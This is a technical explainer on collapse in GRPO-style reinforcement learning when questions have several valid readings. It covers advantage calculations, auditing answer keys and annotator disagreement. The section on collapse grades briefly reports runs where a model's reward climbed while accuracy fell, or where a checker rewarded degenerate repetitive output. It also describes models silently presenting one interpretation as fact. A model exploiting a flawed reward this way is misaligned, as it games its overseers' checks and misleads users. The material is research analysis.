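# Policy collapse in reinforcement learning on questions with several valid interpretations

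## Reinforcement learning on questions with more than one valid reading

Some questions have several reasonable interpretations, or readings, each with its own correct answer. For example, the answer to "What is the capital of Georgia?" is Tbilisi if the question concerns the country and Atlanta if it concerns the US state. Such questions are common in ordinary training data. In *A²Search*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) found more than one valid answer for 27.6% of the training examples in MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that take several lookup steps to answer.

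Reinforcement learning (RL) scores a language model's responses and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it to train models on questions with more than one valid reading. If the scoring accepts only one reading, the model may stop giving answers based on the others. In worse cases, it gives the same response to every question or produces unusable text. Researchers call all of these outcomes "collapse".

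### How training changes the probabilities

The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a question. Suppose that before training, the policy answers the Georgia question with Tbilisi with probability 0.5, Atlanta with probability 0.3, and a wrong answer, such as Batumi or Savannah, with probability 0.2. These figures are hypothetical, and all calculations based on them are illustrative.

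A reward is a number that scores a response. The simplest kind compares the response with an answer key, a list of the answers that count as correct, and gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. If the key for "What is the capital of Georgia?" lists only Tbilisi, then Atlanta, the capital of the US state, gets the same score of 0 as Savannah, which is wrong under either reading.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular RL algorithm for reasoning tasks, turns these rewards into changes in the model. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same question from the current policy and gives each one an advantage, which measures its reward against the rest of the group:

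$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$. A positive advantage raises the probability of a response and a negative one lowers it. Suppose a group of ten responses happens to match the starting probabilities, so that five are Tbilisi, three are Atlanta and two are wrong. If the key lists only Tbilisi, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each Tbilisi response gets an advantage of +1 and all the others get −1. Atlanta is a correct answer, but it gets the same negative advantage as Savannah. If the key lists both cities, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so both capitals get +0.5 and the wrong answers get −2.

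The GRPO update changes the model's parameters to make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A clipping rule limits each step by ignoring a response once its probability has moved more than a set fraction, ε, in the direction its advantage favours (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). If ε is 0.2 and Tbilisi is treated as a single token (the unit of text that a model produces), the update stops raising the probability of Tbilisi when it reaches 0.6. The next batch starts from 0.6, so clipping slows the drift without limiting how far it can go over many batches.

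Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages in groups where nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong. Once nine out of ten sampled responses are Tbilisi, the one Atlanta response has an advantage of −3, compared with −1 at the start.

Preventing collapse requires a constraint besides the reward. This is usually a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, a fixed copy of the policy from before RL. Training on fixed example responses, known as a supervised anchor, serves a similar purpose. Neither is universal. Lambert observes that many RL set-ups for reasoning switch off the KL penalty, and Zhang and colleagues trained their question-answering models without one.

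Entropy measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard formula, $H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\pi(y|x)$, where $x$ is the question and $y$ runs over the possible responses. Using natural logarithms and treating all wrong answers as one outcome, the Georgia policy starts with an entropy of about 1.03. If the probability of Tbilisi rises to 0.98 and the other two probabilities fall to 0.01 each, entropy drops to about 0.11.

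### Three grades of collapse

That last distribution is an example of narrowing, the mildest grade, in which the policy gives nearly all its probability to one valid reading. The wrong answers have almost disappeared, as the developer wanted, but so has Atlanta. Under the Tbilisi-only key the average reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.98, so the run looks like a success. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes this problem for RL on language models in general. Reward improves, drift from the reference model levels off and individual outputs score well, because what is lost is a property of the whole distribution, such as the diversity of outputs, which a score for a single output cannot measure.

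*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) adds theoretical support, identifying loss of diversity as a critical drawback of basic policy gradient, the family of methods from which GRPO derives. The paper studies path planning, where several next steps can be valid at once. This is fairly similar to a question with several readings, but not the same.

In the second grade of collapse, the policy gives the same response to every question. For example, it answers "Tbilisi" both when asked about Georgia and when asked about France, or it declines to answer either question. Detecting this failure requires comparing responses across questions, because "Tbilisi" is a correct answer to the Georgia question. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) studies the version that arises under a majority-vote reward, which uses no labels and rewards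 a response for matching the model's own most common answer. Reasoning improves at first. Later, the model's answers to each question almost all match, so the reward climbs to its maximum, but fewer and fewer of the answers are correct. Many runs end with the model repeating a single answer to every problem.

Constant responses also occur with other rewards. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) shows how policies that are allowed to abstain and are penalised for errors can collapse into abstaining. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), a model trained with GRPO on people's choices between risky options fell into one default prediction. Several fixes failed, but training recovered once the researchers removed a normalisation step from the algorithm.

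The third grade is broken output, in which the text becomes repetitive, empty or malformed and the reward falls. On the Georgia question, the policy might print "Tbilisi Tbilisi Tbilisi" up to the length limit, or a blank line. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports a mathematics run on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, in which reward and accuracy dropped sharply at step 365, only five gradient steps after the first odd readings. The cause was a batch of long, highly repetitive responses that the checker had marked correct.

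*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a coding run that failed in another way. A 14-billion-parameter model had to fix bugs across whole code repositories and almost never succeeded, so in nearly every group, all the responses received a reward of zero. Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps and responses shrank to about four tokens, but the job kept running without an error message.

*Two is better than one* (2026) tested a model trained with Intuitor, a method that uses the model's own confidence as the reward. From step 120 onward, the model produced no correct answers on two mathematics benchmarks, with eight samples per problem on one and sixteen on the other. This shows broken output rather than narrowing, because a narrowed policy would still have solved many of the problems.

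None of these constant-response and broken-output runs used questions chosen for having several readings, so applying their results to the Georgia question is an inference from the shared training method. They do show that low entropy is a poor definition of collapse. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) compares several label-free methods over long training. One ended in over-confident repetition with vanishing entropy. Another ended in trivial answers on which nearly all samples agreed, with accuracy close to zero. A third drifted towards high entropy, although collapse is usually expected to lower it.

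### The other meaning of "model collapse"

The phrase "model collapse" more often refers to a different problem, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) define in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* as a degenerative process across generations of models, in which one generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data. The models first lose information about rare cases, and later converge on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original data.

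Models can collapse onto a single output without any reward. In the simplest case that Shumailov and colleagues treat, with a finite list of possible outputs, sampling error alone causes the collapse, because an output missing from one generation's data never reappears. The chain of models ends on a single output, and the chance of ending on any given output equals its original probability. A chain that began with the Georgia probabilities would therefore end on Tbilisi with probability 0.5, on Atlanta with probability 0.3 and on a wrong answer with probability 0.2. RL with a key that accepts only Tbilisi pushes the same starting policy towards Tbilisi, because the reward favours it, and does so within one run on one model.

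Policy collapse resembles model collapse in that RL also trains a model on its own samples, but the remedies differ. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in each generation, performance degraded only slightly. Adding original text would not correct an answer key that marks Atlanta wrong.

Even the data-feedback literature has no settled definition of "model collapse". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 papers and found eight definitions, some of them in conflict, and they judge several of the best-known scenarios readily avoidable. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) also concludes that training on synthetic data does not always lead to collapse, and that the outcome depends on whether unstable sources contaminate the data. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) uses "Model Collapse" as the name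 of a proposition about RL, which states that under a majority-vote reward the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1. Readers who see the phrase in a title therefore have to check which of the two phenomena the paper is about.

### Hard questions, paraphrases and wrong labels

A low score on a question does not mean that the question has several readings. It may just be hard, with one correct answer that the policy seldom finds. In GRPO, hard questions and questions with several readings behave very differently. If all responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question produces no update. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group contains both correct and incorrect responses, where $p$ is the probability that a single response is correct:

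$$s(p;G) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight responses per group and a hard question at $p = 0.02$, the chance is about 15%, so most groups produce no update. The Georgia question, with an answer key that accepts only Tbilisi, has $p = 0.5$, where the chance peaks at above 99%. Almost every group therefore produces an update, and part of each update makes a correct answer less likely. A developer who kept only the training questions that the model gets right about half the time would keep this one.

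Answers can also differ only in phrasing. "Tbilisi", "It's Tbilisi" and "the city of Tbilisi" all give the same answer to one reading of the question. Zhang and colleagues merge such variants before they count answers, so "five" and "5" count as one. When a policy settles on one phrasing, the entropy of its text falls, but the user loses nothing of substance.

An answer key is wrong if no reading of the question supports it, such as Savannah for the Georgia question, and it has to be replaced. A key that lists only Tbilisi is correct but incomplete, and can be fixed by adding the missing answers. A sensible response earns zero in both cases, so the reward alone can't distinguish them. A key is incomplete rather than wrong if someone can state one interpretation that makes the listed answer right and another that makes the rejected answer right.

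### What a narrowed model costs the user

A user who asks for the capital of Georgia, meaning the US state, and gets "Tbilisi" will probably notice and ask again. The harm is more serious when the user cannot tell that the model chose an interpretation. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) studies this problem. It defines ambiguity collapse as a model settling on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the ways people would ordinarily argue over its meaning. Its examples are contested terms such as "hate speech" and "qualified". The paper is conceptual and contains no RL experiments, but it names training objectives that penalise hedging as one of the causes.

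Gur-Arieh and colleagues divide the risks into three levels: the process (what people no longer work out for themselves), the output (what they see) and the ecosystem (what happens when many people rely on the same resolutions). Narrowing corresponds most directly to an output-level harm they call loss of alternatives. A user who asks what "privacy" means might want to know that some people understand it as control over information and others as freedom from surveillance. If the model gives only one account, its answer doesn't show the user that the other exists. A related harm is that the model's criteria can replace the user's. A hiring manager who asks for the most qualified candidate may have leadership in mind, while the model ranks on some other quality and presents the result as a fact about the candidates. At the ecosystem level, an interpretation can become the default once other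 people reuse the output.

A single answer is still often the right response. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick one interpretation to be useful, and they exclude cases where one sense is clearly correct. If a conversation has been about US state governments, the question about Georgia has one reasonable reading, and mentioning Tbilisi would only add clutter.

Clarifying questions also have drawbacks. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested this on dialogues in which some requests were ambiguous and others were clear. A baseline that followed the model's natural behaviour asked a question in 51.9% of the dialogues that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Its accuracy was 0.782, compared with 0.792 for a baseline that never asked questions. Its reward was also lower, at 0.486 compared with 0.584, because questions were penalised.

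## Finding the questions that have several readings

Before RL begins, a developer can check the training set for correct answers missing from the answer key. Zhang and colleagues automated this check to build A²Search's training data. They started with 49,938 questions, each with one listed answer: 19,938 from MuSiQue, 15,000 from 2Wiki, whose questions also take several lookup steps, and 15,000 from Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of Google search queries. For each question, they sampled many answers, filtered out those that added nothing, checked the rest against evidence, and merged duplicates.

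### Sampling and filtering candidate answers

The sampling step used five search models, which are language models that look up information before they answer. Each model attempted every question 16 times. Each attempt produced a trajectory, which is a record of the model's reasoning, its searches of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, the passages it retrieved and its final answer. This gave 80 trajectories per question and 3.99 million in total. Individual models gave the listed answer at least once on 64% to 79% of the questions, and at least one of the five did so on 86.8%.

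A sixth model then compared each answer with the listed one, and Zhang and colleagues removed answers that meant the same thing. If none of a model's 16 attempts gave the listed answer, they discarded all 16, assuming the model could not solve the question. Where several trajectories gave identical answers, they kept one.

Suppose the key for the Georgia question lists only Tbilisi, and a model answers Tbilisi eight times, Atlanta five times and Savannah three times. One Atlanta trajectory and one Savannah trajectory go forward for checking. But if the model had answered Atlanta all 16 times, the filter would have treated the model as incapable and discarded every answer, even though Atlanta is correct for the US state. This rule of discarding sets without the listed answer removed 27.4% of all the sets of 16. Another 34.9% contained only the listed answer. The filter left 208,829 trajectories,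 5.2% of the original total, spread over 33,997 questions.

Sampling finds only the alternatives that the models produce. If each model gave a valid alternative in 1% of its attempts, 80 attempts would still miss it about 45% of the time. The five search models had also learned from datasets with one answer per question, which may have made them less likely to give the others. A model may also lack the knowledge to answer some readings. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) give the example of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a model may know only one of the films. They found that larger models could answer more of the valid readings, though even the strongest fell well short of answering them all.

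It therefore makes sense to include the policy itself among the sampled models. An answer missing from the answer key affects the reward only when the policy gives that answer, so the policy's own samples show which omissions matter at the start of training.

### Checking the evidence and counting votes

Many of the remaining answers were wrong, so four more models checked the evidence: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI o3 and OpenAI o4-mini. Each read a trajectory and labelled its answer as supported, partially supported or not supported. Only "supported" counted as a vote. The models differed in strictness, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelling 8.5% of the trajectories as supported and o4-mini 20.8%.

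The wording of a question often gives no hint of a second answer. For example, one MuSiQue question asks who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love". The performer, Rodney Crowell, released music on more than one label, so Warner Music Group and Sony Music Entertainment are both defensible answers, but a checker can learn this only from the retrieved passages.

To choose the number of votes required, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 accepted answers at random for each threshold, and two of the authors judged whether they were valid. The last two columns below are rough estimates, the number of answers kept multiplied by the agreement rate.

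| Votes required | Answers kept | Human agreement | Estimated valid | Estimated false |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 of 4 | 56,986 | 64% | 36,500 | 20,500 |
| 2 of 4 | 36,096 | 79% | 28,500 | 7,600 |
| 3 of 4 | 19,529 | 96% | 18,700 | 800 |
| 4 of 4 | 9,655 | 99% | 9,600 | 100 |

They chose three votes. On these estimates, requiring a fourth would have removed about 700 more false answers, but also about 9,200 valid ones. Three votes is still strict, since it loses about half of the valid answers that at least one model accepted. The estimate of 800 false answers is uncertain, because four errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true error rate of about 1% to 10%, or roughly 200 to 1,900 false answers.

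Finally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet merged differently worded versions of the same answer. This affected 28.6% of the candidates.

In total, 19.0% of the questions had at least one alternative answer. The share was highest in MuSiQue at 27.6% (5,498 questions), followed by NQ at 19.3% (2,899) and 2Wiki at 7.2% (1,076). In a coarser check of test benchmarks, with six attempts per model instead of 16, the rates ranged from 7.0% in TriviaQA to 19.7% in MuSiQue.

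These figures count answers, and two valid answers can come from the same reading. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a question about where an Ottoman consort's husband died. The listed answer is Constantinople, and the alternative is Çırağan Palace, which is in Constantinople. Both are right under the same reading and differ only in precision. The answer key should accept both, but the question is not ambiguous in the way the Georgia question is.

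### Hand annotation

The older approach was to have people find the answers. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) hired crowdworkers to annotate 14,042 questions from NQ. Workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to a question and, when they found several, wrote a minimally edited version of the question for each answer. Two workers independently annotated each development and test question, and a third reviewed their work. Each training question was annotated by one worker, without review.

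More than half of the development and test questions and 47% of the training questions had several answers. That is more than twice the rate Zhang and colleagues found in their own sample from NQ. The gap probably comes partly from the strict vote in the automated audit and partly from a broader definition of ambiguity. In a sample of 100 annotated questions, the most common source of ambiguity was an unclear reference to an event (39%). For example, the date the first Harry Potter film "came out" could be 4 November 2001, when it premiered in London, or 16 November, when it opened in cinemas. Unclear references to people or things, as in the Georgia question, made up 23%, and time-dependent questions made up 13%.

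People also find the task hard. Min and colleagues compared the answer sets of two independent workers and found an overlap of 60.8 on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the shares of each set found in the other. Reviewers changed the annotations for 24% of the questions. After review, agreement between workers and the researchers rose to 89.0 on a sample of 50. The training questions, which RL would use, had only a single annotation pass, so their annotations are the least reliable part of the dataset.

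Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) later reused the data for *ASQA*. They asked trained annotators to write paragraph-long answers covering all the readings of 6,790 ambiguous AmbigQA questions. The annotators doubted the listed readings for 474 questions (about 7%), and the researchers removed these, leaving 6,316. The annotators may have raised some of these doubts because of misunderstandings.

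Tang and colleagues re-audited part of AmbigQA to build a cleaner set of 100 questions, and found several kinds of error. For a question about the latest version of iPhone software, AmbigQA listed separate answers for 2014, 2016 and 2017. But "latest" has one answer at any given time, and adding a year changes the question. Another question asked when and where the Winter Olympics began, which is one request in two parts. They also found missing readings, duplicates and factual errors, such as a wrong filming date for *The Texas Chainsaw Massacre*.

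One proposal sets three rules for clarifying an ambiguous question. Each clarified version must have exactly one answer, that answer must also be valid for the original question, and two versions with the same answer count as one. For example, if the original question is "What is the capital of Georgia?", then "What is the capital of the US state of Georgia?" is an acceptable clarification. "What was the capital of colonial Georgia?" has a single answer, Savannah, but is not acceptable because the original question asks about the present.

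Part of this check can be automated. In Tang and colleagues' method, CircleClar, a model lists plausible answers in six separate passes. For each candidate, it writes a clarified question and answers that question ten times. The method keeps a candidate only if at least six of the ten answers match it. With the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on the cleaned questions, average precision was 73%, compared with 40% when the model listed answers once, but the method found fewer of the reference answers (74% compared with 80%). With the stronger GPT-5.5, precision barely improved, at 81% compared with 79%. The check has no access to outside evidence, so a wrong answer that the model gives consistently will pass.

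Hand annotation remains affordable for a small training set. Min and colleagues paid $0.75 per question for each worker who searched for answers and $0.15 for a review. At those 2020 rates, one unreviewed pass over 49,938 questions would cost about $37,000, and two workers plus a review would cost up to about $82,000. Multi-step questions would probably cost more. The automated audit uses four models to check 208,829 trajectories, which takes about 835,000 model calls in addition to the sampling. A sensible compromise is to run the automated audit on everything and have people check a random sample of what it accepts and what it rejects. The rejected sample is important because an agreement rate measured only on accepted answers doesn't account for the ones the audit missed.

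### Disagreement between annotators

Many datasets already contain several people's answers to the same question. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, call annotator disagreement the most readily available source of training data for ambiguous questions. If three annotators say the capital of Georgia is Tbilisi and two say Atlanta, the dataset contains both readings, unless someone kept only the majority answer.

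Disagreement between annotators is an unreliable sign that a question has several readings. Min and colleagues report that pairs of annotators on the NQ test questions gave matching answers only 49.2% of the time. They attribute much of this to ambiguity, but they compared answers as text strings, so "5" and "five" would count as a disagreement. Factual mistakes also cause disagreement.

*Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2022) offers a way to separate these causes. Its annotators took existing answers to questions about images and grouped them by the question they addressed, even when the answers were not similar. They then rewrote the question for each group. In the Georgia example, Atlanta and Savannah would go into one group because both answer the question about the US state. They disagree about a fact, and one of them is wrong. Tbilisi would go into another group because it answers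 the question about the country.

Pooling the labels before examining them destroys this information. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the problem with 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts on locally sensitive topics. Three people marked each of three responses to every prompt as acceptable or not. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses each had the support of two or more judges. Keeping only the most popular response would discard the others that most judges accepted. The paper's first example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 if the question concerns the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if it concerns the formation of Malaysia.

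The 79% figure is weaker evidence of distinct readings than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and if each judgment were an independent random draw at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have two or more responses with majority support. When all three judges had to accept a response, 21.5% of prompts had several accepted responses, compared with about 18% expected by chance. Chua and colleagues give better evidence in their examples of participants accepting a discarded response for a coherent local reason. The study clearly shows that choosing one winner discards responses that most judges accepted, but not how many of those responses express different readings. Any effect on RL is an inference, because the researchers trained no reward model.

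### What each kind of error does to training

If an audit misses a valid alternative, the answer key stays as it was, and the policy still loses reward for a correct answer. Adding a false alternative introduces a new error, because the policy then earns reward for a wrong answer.

Suppose the two wrong answers in the illustrative group of ten responses to the Georgia question are Savannah and Batumi. With both capitals in the key, Savannah has an advantage of −2. If the audit wrongly adds Savannah to the key, its advantage becomes +0.33, and training makes that answer more likely. This difference justifies a strict threshold when the developer plans to add answers to the key.

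The balance changes when the reward depends on whether a question is labelled "ambiguous". Saparina and Lapata reward a model for covering all the listed answers on ambiguous questions and for avoiding extra answers on the others. If the audit passed an ambiguous question as clear, this reward would penalise the model for mentioning Atlanta alongside Tbilisi. They also repeat ambiguous examples until there are three for every clear one. One of their datasets has 741 ambiguous and 5,727 clear training examples, so each ambiguous example, along with any error in its label, appears about 23 times as often as a clear one.

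### Choosing what to do with a flagged question

Dropping the question is the easiest option. A developer needs only a reason to suspect a problem, not a verified list of answers, and so can use a loose threshold such as one vote out of four. Each false alarm then loses one training question. Dropping suits questions with too many readings to list, and Stelmakh and colleagues removed 417 questions with more than six. But dropping every MuSiQue question with a verified alternative would remove more than a quarter of the set, and the policy would get little practice with the kind of ambiguous questions users ask.

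Rewriting turns one ambiguous question into several clear ones. The Georgia question becomes one about the country and one about the US state, each with a single answer, so a simple reward works unchanged. Rewriting is the best option for time-dependent questions, where adding a date is usually enough. Adding answers from earlier years to the iPhone question's key would instead reward outdated information. However, training on rewritten questions does not teach the policy what to do when a user leaves out the detail. Each rewrite also has to pass the tests that Tang and colleagues set out.

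If the policy has to handle questions as users phrase them, the developer can keep the wording and add the other valid answers to the answer key. Zhang and colleagues did this, and their model outperformed one trained on the same questions with the original keys. This option depends most on the quality of the audit, since every answer in the key earns reward. It works best for factual questions with a short list of answers that someone can verify.

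If a policy is being trained to ask clarifying questions, the ambiguity must also be recognisable from the question alone. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), which presents a benchmark for clarifying questions, keeps only examples whose ambiguity a competent assistant could recognise this way, then checks source documents to confirm that the different readings are real. The Georgia question would pass this filter, but the record-label question would probably fail, because a policy without a search tool has no reason to ask which label the user means. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) similarly filters AmbigQA by checking that models agree with the human annotators about whether a question is ambiguous.

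For contested questions, such as whether a post counts as hate speech, there may be no list of correct answers to check responses against. The developer can then record the annotators' disagreement as a distribution, for example 60% for one judgment and 40% for the other. Unlike a list of accepted answers, this shows how common each view is. It needs more annotators than most datasets have, since three people can only produce shares of zero, one third, two thirds or one. The shares also reflect only the people asked, and a popular answer can still be factually wrong. If the reward for each response equals its share of the votes, the policy gets the highest average reward by always giving the most popular answer.

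## How the reward drives the policy to a single reading

An answer key for the Georgia question can list only Tbilisi, sometimes Tbilisi and sometimes Atlanta, or both cities every time. Without a KL penalty, all three keys can lead to a policy that answers only Tbilisi, though at very different speeds. The illustrative calculations below start from the same policy as before, which answers Tbilisi with probability 0.5, Atlanta with probability 0.3 and a wrong answer with probability 0.2.

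### A key that lists one reading

Suppose the key lists only Tbilisi, and a group of eight responses contains five Tbilisi and three Atlanta. All eight are correct, but GRPO counts the three Atlanta responses as failures. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each Tbilisi response gets an advantage of +0.77 and each Atlanta response gets −1.29. The exact figures depend on the implementation. For example, *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when computing the variance, which gives +0.72 and −1.21.

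Over many groups, common answers influence training more than rare ones because they are sampled more often. In a softmax policy, an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, called a logit. On average, training changes each logit at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. Without the division by the standard deviation, the logit for Tbilisi rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The logit for Atlanta falls at 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the logit for the wrong answers, treated as one outcome, falls at 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Atlanta therefore becomes less likely relative to the wrong answers as well as to Tbilisi.

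Under this key, an Atlanta response never has a positive advantage, so the shift toward Tbilisi can slow down but not reverse. Once the probability of Tbilisi reaches 0.98, about 85% of groups of eight contain only Tbilisi responses and produce no update. The remaining groups push the probability up further. The developer has to add Atlanta to the key, because changing the group size or the learning rate would still leave Tbilisi as the only rewarded answer.

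### A key that varies between readings

Suppose five annotators answered the Georgia question, three with Tbilisi and two with Atlanta, and the developer picks one annotator's answer at random each time the question comes up. The key is then Tbilisi 60% of the time and Atlanta 40%. A policy that answered in the same proportions would earn less reward on average than one that always answered Tbilisi.

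If the policy answers Tbilisi with probability $q$ and Atlanta otherwise, its average reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

The expected reward is highest when $q = 1$, meaning the policy always answers Tbilisi. That policy earns 0.60, while one that matches the 60/40 split in the answer keys earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The policy cannot tell which key applies on a given occasion, so each time it answers Atlanta it gives up a 60% chance of reward for a 40% chance. A 51/49 split has the same optimum, although the pressure towards it is weaker.

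The starting policy earns an average reward of 0.42 and an Atlanta response earns 0.40, so Atlanta's advantage before scaling is only −0.02 at first. As Tbilisi responses become more common, the average reward rises towards 0.60 and Atlanta's advantage falls towards −0.20.

Supervised training on the annotators' answers would instead teach the model the 60/40 split, because the loss measures how well it predicts the whole mix of answers.

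### A key that accepts both readings

If the answer key lists both cities, a policy earns the maximum reward by always answering Tbilisi, by always answering Atlanta, or by mixing the two in any proportion. Training can still shift the policy toward one reading, even though both earn the same reward.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a simple softmax policy that picks one outcome from a fixed list. They assume idealised training, with unlimited samples and infinitely small steps. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ its reward minus the policy's average reward. Each logit changes at the rate $p_i a_i$, so the ratio between two outcomes changes as follows:

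$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

The policy answers Tbilisi with probability 0.5 and Atlanta with probability 0.3. Each answer earns 1 and the average reward is 0.8, so both have an advantage of 0.2. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities grows at (0.5 − 0.3)(1 − 0.8) = 0.04 per unit of training time. GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the reward, which is 0.4 here, and this raises the rate to 0.10. The answers are equally good, but Tbilisi comes up more often, so it gets more reinforcement and becomes even more likely.

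Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that the ratio between outcomes grows exponentially. For answers with equal rewards, this overstates the speed. The advantage of a correct answer is equal to the probability of a wrong one, so the drift slows as the wrong answers disappear. If the policy made no mistakes to begin with, there would be no drift at all. Solving the equations for the Georgia policy gives these approximate values:

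| Wrong answers | Tbilisi | Atlanta | Units of training time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 60 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 570 |

When the key accepts both answers, Atlanta gains slightly at first because it takes some of the probability that the wrong answers lose. By the time only 1% of answers are wrong, the policy still answers Atlanta about a fifth of the time. It would eventually narrow to Tbilisi, but each further step takes much longer than the last. Under the Tbilisi-only key, Atlanta counts as a wrong answer and disappears with the others. Adding Atlanta to the key therefore removes most of the pressure towards one reading.

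The same slowdown occurs in GRPO. When all eight responses in a group are correct, every advantage is zero, whether all eight say Tbilisi or four say Tbilisi and four say Atlanta. About 17% of groups are like this at the start, and 92% are once wrong answers fall to 1% of responses. These groups do not make the narrowing worse, but they cannot undo it, because both answers earn full marks and GRPO gets no signal to raise the probability of Atlanta.

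An answer can also start with a higher probability because the policy has more ways of reaching it. Sinha and colleagues tested this on a grid where 35 paths led to one outcome and seven led to another with the same reward. The policy trained with GRPO reached both outcomes early in training, but by the end almost all its samples reached the one with 35 paths, despite a bonus for high entropy. For a language model, the paths would be different chains of reasoning. If more chains lead to Tbilisi than to Atlanta, Tbilisi starts with a higher probability even if each chain is equally likely.

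### What sampling noise adds

A real group is a small sample, and it may miss a valid answer entirely. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, analyse what happens to the answers a group misses. They use the term over-sharpening for any update that lowers the probability of a correct answer. Their formula for the policy that one group of $G$ responses favours is

$$\hat\pi(o_i) = \frac{1}{Z'}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{N_i A_i}{\beta G}\right)$$

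Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $N_i$ is the number of times answer $o_i$ appears in the group, $A_i$ is its advantage, and β is the weight of a KL penalty. $Z'$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer missing from the group has $N_i = 0$, so its exponential is 1 and its probability is divided by $Z'$, which makes the answer less likely if $Z'$ is greater than 1.

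For example, suppose the answer key lists both cities and a group contains six answers of Tbilisi, two wrong answers and none of Atlanta. The advantages are +0.58 for Tbilisi and −1.73 for the wrong answers. With β set to 1, $Z'$ is 1.20. The probability of Tbilisi rises from 0.50 to 0.64, and the probability of Atlanta falls from 0.30 to 0.25, although no Atlanta answer was marked wrong.

Fan and colleagues present the formula as the exact optimum for the group, but their proof drops a factor of $1/\pi(o_i)$ between two lines. The formula is correct for a single gradient step of size 1/β on the logits of a softmax policy that starts at the reference model. The example therefore holds for one update, but the formula does not reliably predict the policy at the end of training.

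They also show that $Z'$ exceeds 1 whenever every correct answer in the group is more probable than every wrong one. This is common on questions the policy already answers well. The effect disappears when all the sampled answers are correct.

A group can also miss Tbilisi and favour Atlanta, but this is much rarer. At the starting probabilities, 0.4% of groups of eight miss Tbilisi and 5.8% miss Atlanta. If Atlanta's probability falls to 0.05, 66% of groups miss it. Sampling noise therefore makes it harder for a rare answer to recover.

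Fan and colleagues showed this process with a small softmax classifier. They trained it for 500 steps on an input representing a Persian cat and rewarded both "Cat" and "Persian". These labels differ in precision, not interpretation, but the reward has the same structure as the two-city key. The classifier always settled on one label, and which one depended on early sampling noise. Larger groups delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

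The speed of collapse depended on how the researchers computed advantages and which optimiser they used. Collapse was fastest with raw rewards, probably because a group of correct answers still reinforces whichever ones it contains. It was slowest with normalised advantages, as in GRPO. With momentum, which carries over part of each earlier update, the classifier collapsed within about 20 steps at every group size. AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, also sped up the collapse.

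Fan and colleagues also show that, with unlimited samples and a KL penalty, the best policy raises the probability of all equally rewarded correct answers by the same factor, so the ratio of Tbilisi's probability to Atlanta's stays the same. This is consistent with Sinha and colleagues' result, because Fan and colleagues describe the optimum of an objective with a penalty, while Sinha and colleagues' equation describes the path that training takes without one.

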